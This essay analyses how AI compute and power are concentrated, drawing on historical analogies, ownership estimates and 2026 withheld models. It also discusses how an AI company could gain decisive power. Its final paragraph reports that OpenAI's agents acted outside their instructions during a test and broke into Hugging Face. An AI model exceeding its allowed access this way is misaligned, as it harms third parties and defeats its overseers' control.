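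Officials raised the limits so often because ordinary computers kept reaching them. Before a revision in September 1993, exporters needed a licence for anything faster than 12.5 MTOPS, about the speed of a $1,000 home computer. At the 1999 briefing, Commerce Secretary William Daley showed reporters a PlayStation games console that would have been restricted under the old limits. He said the most widely used laptops were already more powerful than the supercomputers whose export the government had restricted in 1993.

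Manufacturers also wanted the limits raised. According to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993), industry lobbyists spent six weeks meeting officials and got exactly the numbers they had asked for. In 1999 the government estimated that leaving the rules unchanged would cost American companies nearly $4 billion in sales over four years. It argued that the lost sales would hurt national security, because the companies used their profits to develop the next generation of computers for the armed forces.

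The limits' biggest weakness was that buyers could connect several slower computers to make a fast one. Sandia National Laboratories had done much the same on a larger scale. Its *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* reports that ASCI Red first passed a trillion operations per second with 7,264 Pentium Pro processors. Intel sold the same processor for business computers.

In *Export Controls* (2000), congressional auditors at GAO called the whole system of limits on computer exports ineffective. People had already built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. But experts at Los Alamos told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, its operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data themselves. The limits could therefore still slow a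 foreign laboratory's work, even if they could not stop it from reaching the restricted speeds.

It was also hard to check what buyers did with their computers. Hamre thought inspectors could follow a product that sold ten units a month, but not one that sold 100,000. In the late 1990s, after the United States refused several licences, Russia got hold of 16 IBM computers and installed them at the site where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

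These controls worked best when a few companies sold a few large machines to customers they knew. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips today, so current controls on AI chips have an advantage that the 1990s controls had lost.

### From record speed to desktop

The Cray-1A gives a rough measure of how long an advantage in speed lasted. In 1977 it cost $8.86 million and could perform at most 160 million calculations per second on numbers with decimal points. In 1999, Apple began selling the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that American government rules classed as a supercomputer for a few months. Its slowest version could perform between 800 million and 3.2 billion such calculations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*.

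The G4 was at least five times as fast as the Cray, so an earlier desktop must have already matched the Cray. If desktop speeds doubled every 18 months, the G4's lead amounts to 3.5 to 6.5 years of progress. Desktops would then have matched the Cray between about 1993 and 1996, or 16 to 19 years after NCAR bought it. This estimate compares peak speeds, and the two computers may have handled numbers with different precision, so it could easily be off by several years.

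The laboratories also got faster computers during that time. When the G4 went on sale in 1999, ASCI Red was at least 300 times as fast. A person with a G4 could do what a national laboratory had done in the 1970s, but far less than a laboratory could do at that time.

Whether the spread of older computers matters depends on the task. A design for a working bomb stays useful even if someone else has a faster computer, so a country that reaches the necessary speed 20 years late can still become a nuclear power. In codebreaking, both sides' computers matter, because cheaper computing also lets the target use stronger ciphers. If AI's power depends mainly on being ahead of others, the spread of last decade's chips would do little to reduce the leader's power.

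### The American atomic monopoly

People who write about compute also compare it with other things that have given their holders power. Because they tend to choose dramatic cases, the comparisons can help explain what made a lead useful, but not how often a lead becomes permanent.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949. It won the war against Japan but did not go on to dominate the world. In June 1948, the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin even though it had no bomb. The United States and its allies flew in food and coal for almost a year instead of forcing their way through or attacking.

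One reason was that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs, and its bombers needed bases within reach of their targets. The Soviet army in Europe was much larger than the Western forces facing it and might have overrun much of the continent in response to an attack.

American leaders may also not have wanted to dominate the world. They sent most of their soldiers home after World War II, and in 1946 they proposed putting atomic energy under international control, a proposal the Soviet Union rejected. We can't tell from the outcome whether a lack of means or a lack of will was decisive, because either alone would have led to much the same behavior.

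Atomic bombs could destroy a city, but they couldn't do the work of the soldiers and officials who govern one. AI might. The bomb and AI also have different bottlenecks. Los Alamos could do its calculations with punched cards, but it had to wait for factories to produce enough uranium and plutonium. Spies gave the Soviet Union bomb designs, but it still had to build such factories itself. A rival that stole an AI model would face a similar delay only if it lacked the chips to run it.

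### Oil and steel

IAPS compares compute with oil and steelmaking capacity. All three are scarce and useful to both armies and economies, and a government can restrict access to them. IAPS's main example is the Second World War, when the Allies had much more oil than Germany and the United States cut off oil exports to Japan in 1941.

Oil could be controlled because large deposits existed in only a few places, and most of it travelled in ships that a navy could stop. Countries also had to replace it constantly. Once Japan had burned its reserves, its ships and aircraft would be useless, so the embargo put the country under pressure within months. Chips last for years, so a country that can no longer buy them can keep using the ones it has, and falls behind only as others buy better ones.

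Japan did not give in to the embargo. It attacked the United States in December 1941 and seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies a few months later. A country that controls a vital resource can therefore badly harm a rival and still fail to get what it wants. IAPS argues that advanced chip production is even more concentrated than oil production, which would make chips harder to replace by conquest. But a rival might also have more reason to attack the factories, since destroying a few would cut off everyone else's supply.

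Governments could control steel for a different reason. Many countries had iron ore and coal, but steelworks were large, expensive and impossible to move. After the Second World War, France, West Germany and four of their neighbours placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that none of them could secretly prepare for another war. Data centres are also large and fixed, so governments could supervise them similarly. But customers in other countries can use a data centre over the internet, so inspectors would have to know who was using the chips as well as where they were.

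Courts could break up a company even when it controlled most of a vital resource. Standard Oil once refined about 90 percent of American oil, but in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up. The company had great influence over prices and politicians, but it had no army or police force to resist a court.

### The East India Company

In a column for Bloomberg, Gautam Mukunda uses the example of the British East India Company to warn that an AI company could come to hold the powers of a state. At its height, the Company had about 260,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army, and they swore loyalty to the Company rather than to the Crown. It also minted coins, ran courts and collected taxes.

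The East India Company was founded in 1600 and spent most of its first 150 years as a trader. It became a ruler by adding force and legal authority to its wealth. A royal charter gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia, and local rulers gave it rights within their territories. In 1765, after its army won several battles, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It could then use those taxes to pay for more soldiers. Mukunda notes that it increased them during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

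The East India Company depended on Indians, who made up most of its army and, as bankers and officials, helped finance and run its government. An AI company would need substitutes for all of these people before it could rule in the same way. Mukunda points out that no AI company has a quarter of a million soldiers, but adds that the role of drones in Ukraine suggests an AI company might not need them.

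The Company became increasingly answerable to the British government, though Mukunda describes it as answerable only to its shareholders. In 1772 it nearly went bankrupt and had to ask the government for a loan. Parliament responded by regulating it, and in 1784 put its political affairs under a government board. Later laws took away its trading monopolies. Parliament imposed these limits even though nearly a quarter of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned shares in the Company or received money from it.

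The East India Company lost its power after many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857. Britain put down the uprising and took over the Company's territory and army in 1858. It could do so because it had its own troops and because the Company's directors and legal base were in London. An AI company with its data centres and managers in one country would be similarly vulnerable to that country's government, unless it already controlled the government or its armed forces.

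The East India Company governed much of India for about a century before Parliament removed it. The people of those territories had no vote in the Parliament that regulated the Company, and they did not regain power when Parliament intervened. The British Crown then ruled them until 1947.

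## Who owns and uses AI computing power

The NSA and the weapons laboratories bought many of the fastest computers of their time with public money. Today's AI supercomputers belong mostly to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 500 of them from 2019 to 2025. In that dataset, companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to a summary by Epoch AI.

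Cost may explain much of the change. The cost and power needs of the leading machines doubled every year. If that continued, the largest one in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and draw 9 gigawatts, nearly five times the power capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. Few public research budgets could pay for it. A government that wants this much computing power will probably have to rent it from companies or use its legal authority over them.

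### The largest owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any single leading hyperscaler.

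No public register lists who owns which chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each manufacturer sold, mainly from the manufacturer's revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total, has told investors that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It doesn't publish each customer's share, so Epoch AI takes that from outside analysts.

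Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Microsoft accounts for 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centres brought in about 88 percent of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales would be 21 to 22 percent. Its share of the chips would be slightly higher, because hyperscalers seem to pay 5 to 10 percent less than other buyers.

Epoch AI used company accounts to check its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025. If the share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. That seemed unlikely during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13 percent. Such adjustments are sensible but still depend on judgement.

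The estimates also change as Epoch AI finds mistakes. It had earlier put the five hyperscalers' share at about two thirds. In April 2026, it discovered that it had counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents a second time under "other" owners, which made the world total about 5 percent too large. Correcting the total raises a 67 percent share to about 70 percent, which probably explains most of the change in its estimate.

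The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of American export controls. Chinese companies officially owned roughly a million, so the smuggled chips would raise their share to between 6.5 and 13 percent. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which are counted in ownership data as belonging to the foreign cloud company.

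The company figures end in December 2025 because those for early 2026 weren't final when Epoch AI calculated the shares. Customs records cover a later period, but they show where chips went, not who owns them. Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which makes the shipments easier to follow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. In the first half of 2026, the United States received 78 percent of new compute, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many were slower models.

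By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak computing power but about 73 percent of its estimated capacity to run AI agents, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A company with mostly new chips could therefore run a larger share of the world's agents than its share of H100-equivalents.

### The largest users

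OpenAI owns very few chips, but it probably used more AI compute than any other developer at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026. The last column compares each estimate with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
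| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but data centres need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been running, and OpenAI's share would be 15 percent. Epoch AI therefore gives a range of 10 to 15 percent for OpenAI.

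The five developers' shares add up to 38 percent of 16 million. Dividing by 12 million instead gives 51 percent, but this is too high, because the longer delay assumed in the 12 million figure would also mean fewer chips running at Google and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest went to other developers' models and to systems that choose advertisements and social media posts.

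The intervals differ in width because some companies disclose more than others. OpenAI has reported that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into a number of chips, using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time. A second calculation, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the first result.

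The estimate for Anthropic relies on a less neutral source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Both could be true if Anthropic used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. OpenAI's figure for a competitor could also be biased, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error in it.

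For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to estimate how Google divides its chips. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that half still runs DeepMind's models for business customers, so the calculation is

DeepMind's share of Google's compute = (0.5 × 0.35) + (0.5 × 0.57) = 0.46

DeepMind's estimated share of Google's computing power is 46 percent, based on 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, so DeepMind's share would be about 1.6 million. The even split comes from Google, but the 35 and 57 percent figures are largely Epoch AI's guesses, and DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

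It's also debatable which chips count as a developer's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including the chips it uses for this could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. Epoch AI leaves them out, which seems right for assessing OpenAI's power, since OpenAI probably couldn't switch those chips to its own research.

### How fast a share can grow

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025. A developer whose computing power keeps growing faster than everyone else's will eventually have more than all of them combined. How long this takes depends on its starting share and the ratio of the two growth rates.

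Suppose a developer's compute triples every year while everyone else's doubles. The ratio between them then grows by 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5-fold, a year. A developer with 12.5 percent of the world's compute, the middle of the range for OpenAI, has one unit for every seven that others have, so

years to reach half = ln(others' compute ÷ developer's compute) ÷ ln(developer's growth ÷ others' growth) = ln 7 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 4.8

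A group with 40 percent of AI computing power, slightly more than the five developers' combined share, has two units of computing power for every three that others hold. It reaches half of the total in exactly one year.

| Yearly growth of the developer or group | Yearly growth of everyone else | Years from 12.5% to half | Years from 40% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 4.8 | 1.0 |
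| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 10.7 | 2.2 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 4.1 | 0.9 |

A small change in the assumed growth rates makes a large difference to the timeline. If everyone else's compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of doubling, a developer that triples its own compute each year would need more than ten years to reach half of the total.

The world's AI computing power appears to be more than doubling each year. Emberson found that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), while Li found that it grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). This slowdown is consistent with chip sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year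 since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock should eventually grow at about the same rate.

These world totals include the developers' own compute. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again while the world's grew 2.6-fold, everyone else's compute would grow about 2.4-fold. The last row of the table is therefore closest to OpenAI's recent growth.

Epoch AI gives a similar illustration for OpenAI and Anthropic together. It assumes that they start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their joint share would then double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five. It would exceed 100 percent a year later, so by then either the two developers would have to slow their growth or the world would have to build chips faster.

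OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to keep adding computing power for a while. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A developer can also rent a rival's chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of a second site. Colossus 1 equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

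Money will probably limit a developer's growth well before it reaches half. In the 4.8-year example, the developer's computing power grows about 195-fold. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, as it has in the past, OpenAI's yearly computing bill would rise about 55-fold, from $16 billion to roughly $900 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI expected all companies' combined investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

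Most of that investment comes from hyperscalers, which are also running short of cash. An analyst quoted in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) expected the four largest to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would bring in. They can borrow the difference, but lenders will want evidence that customers will pay for the computing power. Epoch AI thinks that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, fourfold growth could continue only if AI greatly accelerated the whole economy. The growth route to decisive power assumes that AI will do this. A developer might then be able to pay for the chips, but its competitors might be able to pay for them too.

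### Concentration along the supply chain

Owners and users of AI chips depend on suppliers that often have much larger market shares than they do. In a preprint, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these markets using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure that competition authorities use when they review mergers:

index = 10,000 × sum of the squared market shares

A market with one seller scores 10,000, and one with four equal sellers scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score. American authorities consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

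| Market | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one company) | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
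| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

The markets closest to the public are the least concentrated by this measure. Akimitsu finds much higher scores for manufacturing and for the metals needed for chips. The preprint gives no index for AI chip design, but one company supplies about 86 percent of these chips, and that share alone would give a score of nearly 7,400.

Nvidia's share is smaller when Google's and Amazon's own chips are counted. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 65 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or over 13 million of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The higher figure for Nvidia's share may leave out chips that cloud companies design for their own data centres. Buyers also have some alternatives. Google rents out its TPUs, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them in 2026.

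The low score for AI models is less reliable. It is based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to models from many companies. The data leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so the real market could be much more concentrated. Chinese open models, which anyone can download, received about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, far above China's share of computing power. American cloud companies can run such models on their own chips.

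Akimitsu also explains how a shortage of a cheap material can threaten the chip industry. If gallium accounts for 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling the price of gallium raises that cost by only 0.1 percent. But a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

A monopoly on one input isn't enough to dominate AI. ASML could stop selling lithography machines, but it couldn't use them to make an AI system without chip factories, memory and electricity. TSMC needs ASML's machines, and Nvidia needs TSMC's factories. These companies are in different countries and have different owners, so no company or state controls the whole supply chain.

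### Why the market for models may concentrate

According to Akimitsu, Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue that the market for AI models naturally tends towards concentration because developers benefit from economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent. With economies of scale, each unit becomes cheaper as a company produces more. Economies of scope arise when the same resources serve several products, as when one general model can write software, translate documents and answer customers' questions.

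Scale favours the leader because it spreads the cost of training over more sales. In a hypothetical example, two companies each spend $1 billion on training a model, and running it costs $1 per task. If the first sells a billion tasks and the second 100 million, the average cost per task, including training, is $2 for the first and $11 for the second.

| | Training cost per task | Running cost per task | Total |
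|---|---|---|---|
| First company | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Second company | $10 | $1 | $11 |

The first company can charge $3 and still make a billion dollars in profit, while the second would lose money at any price below $11. The first can spend that profit on a better model, which attracts more customers. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies can sell enough to recover its cost.

Companies behind the leaders can avoid some of this cost by copying known methods, distilling a competitor's model or building on an open one. The spread of usage on OpenRouter suggests that many still find customers. This could change if the leaders stopped selling access to their best models, but they would lose the revenue that lets them afford training.

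### One company's share and a group's

No company owned or used most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The largest owner had about a quarter, and the largest user had 10 to 15 percent. Shares exceed half only when several companies are counted together, such as the five hyperscalers, whose combined share was 71 percent.

These companies compete with each other, and any one of them can rent chips to a customer the others have turned away. The concentration index partly reflects the difference between one owner and several competitors. A single company with 71 percent would add 5,041 points to the index, while five companies with equal parts of that 71 percent would add 1,008. The index doesn't show whether the five are secretly cooperating, but to act as one, they would have to agree on whom to supply and how to divide the gains, and keep each other from breaking the agreement.

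Growth in a group's share may not bring any member closer to a majority. If OpenAI and Anthropic together reached 80 percent and split it equally, each would have 40 percent and an equal rival. The shares of owners and users also overlap. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so adding Google's one-quarter share to Anthropic's 7 percent would count some chips twice.

A company can still have more computing power in reserve than its current use suggests. If Google had given DeepMind all its 3.4 million running H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, DeepMind would have had about twice as much compute as OpenAI, though only about a fifth of the world's total. Google would have had to break its contracts with cloud customers and shut down AI systems that its search and advertising businesses depend on, which would have been very expensive. A company that expected to gain decisive power might accept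 that cost.

The United States has more than half of the world's AI computing power. But its government doesn't own most of the chips there, and to use them all together it would have to take control of them from competing companies.

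## How withheld AI systems have been used

A developer can have exclusive use of an AI system without having most of the world's chips. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built models that they kept wholly or partly from the public, and published some of what they did with them. These cases are a practical test of the priority-task argument. If it is right, the developers should have reserved the models for a few valuable tasks while most people's work went on as before. Which tasks they chose also matters, because some could help a developer stay ahead.

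### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company did not yet have safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was worried about large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks that year.

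Eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, got access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million worth of free use for this work.

The model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several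 flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding flaws had become easier than verifying them, reporting them to the software's maintainers and repairing them. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

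This was urgent, specialised work of the kind Moravec expected scarce machines to do. But a list of unknown flaws in every major operating system also shows how to break into them, and for a time Anthropic knew of many that the owners of the affected machines did not. An intelligence agency with the same model could have kept the list secret. Anthropic reported flaws to the maintainers, and for many of those not yet fixed, it published hashes, short codes that can later prove it knew the details without revealing them.

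Anthropic also decided which organisations could protect themselves first. In June, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It was extending access to about 200 at the time.

Anthropic's partners had this advantage to themselves only briefly. OpenAI introduced its own cyber model in mid-April, and two weeks later Dataconomy (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to distribute the next version more widely than Anthropic had distributed Mythos. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a model of similar ability with safeguards against dangerous uses.

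By November, Anthropic's restricted and public models were almost the same. Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations, and Fable 5.2, for everyone else, share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent, a gap Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The two differ mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Vetted customers pay $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, 68 percent less than Anthropic originally charged for Mythos Preview.

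The wider release had no obvious effect on ordinary people's security. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But such polls could easily miss attacks on companies or governments, and they can't separate the effect of Fable's safeguards from that of the repairs.

### GPT-6 Astra

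OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, it found preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical level of cyber risk under its safety rules, and delayed the release for more testing. OpenAI later confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

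When the release began on 3 September, what people could do with Astra depended on who they were.

| Group | Access to Astra |
|---|---|
| A small group of testers, including the US government and protectors of critical infrastructure | Full cyber capabilities |
| Approved organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber-defence programme | Common defensive tasks, but no development of attacks |
| Paying ChatGPT users and software developers | General use from a few days later, without the most powerful cyber capabilities |

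OpenAI declined to name the companies among the testers, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check OpenAI's statement that it chose them for their role in protecting infrastructure.

OpenAI's own staff had been using Astra for longer, and were already running experiments with Astra-class models in late July. Before the release, the company also used an internal version on ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of Sol, a cheaper model. One of the fields was lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer encryption methods. A spy agency that privately discovered a weakness there could gain a great deal from very little computing.

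In November, OpenAI put a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on general sale for 20 percent less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the new model ran arbitrary code in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI restricted cyber requests so tightly that the new model was less useful than the old one even for permitted security work, but paying customers could use the better model for other work immediately.

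Both companies restricted a few dangerous functions and sold the rest. An accountant could use nearly the same AI as a bank's security team, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a scarce system doesn't affect ordinary work.

### An unreleased model for mathematics

OpenAI has kept another model entirely from the public and used it on open problems in mathematics. The best known concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to each.

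The model had been in training since 28 August 2026. On 1 September, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems and set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem and moved agents to it from the others. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof that a singularity can form.

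The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or on average

130 billion tokens ÷ (88 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 410,000 tokens per second

In the earlier example, the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 produced 85 million tokens a second. The agents' output would be 0.5% of that. Even if the new model needed ten times as much computing power per token, the project would have taken about a twentieth of those chips for less than four days. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million tokens written, the output would have cost $6.5 million. A company can therefore pursue a major scientific goal with a withheld model while still serving its customers.

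The speed of the response also matters for competition. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been studying a closely related problem, and the rumour turned out to be about their work. OpenAI acknowledges that the two solved that problem first and denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before it was public. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as being about whether researchers can safely use a leading developer's tools for unpublished discoveries. If they can't, the developer could have an advantage in any field where people rely on its AI.

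On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model, covering 372 groups of results. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

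About 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

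Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the computer-checked Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the written one, although he thought the Lean version did solve the problem. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another prize problem, on the mathematical basis of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. By then OpenAI was withholding the proof as well as the model that produced it, so other mathematicians could neither use the proof nor check it for mistakes.

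OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model responsibly, but the public still had no access at the end of November. This case fits the priority-task argument well, because a few researchers chose very difficult problems for a powerful system and the results changed little outside mathematics. However, some mathematicians saw the publication of the results as an exercise of power. The Association for Human Mathematics, which objected to the publication of hundreds of papers at once, asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

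### AI research inside the companies

AI research can directly produce a better AI system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company uses AI for this research. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher's use of AI agents would have cost a customer more than $600 a day, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. For the tenth of researchers who used agents most, the figure was more than $7,000 a day.

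Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of this use had recently been doubling roughly every month. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed a steep rise in late July. His best guess was that staff had just received the model that later became GPT-6 Astra (Willison 2026). If he is right, OpenAI's researchers were using the model more than a month before customers could.

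Running time is a poor measure of useful research, though. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as its measures of AI use.

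Anthropic has published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends on how accurate their ratings are.

Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress, which is compatible with the index. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the actual gain could be larger, but doubling the speed would require time savings across much more of the research.

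In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted outside their instructions during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a company can have a powerful AI system without being able to fully control it.

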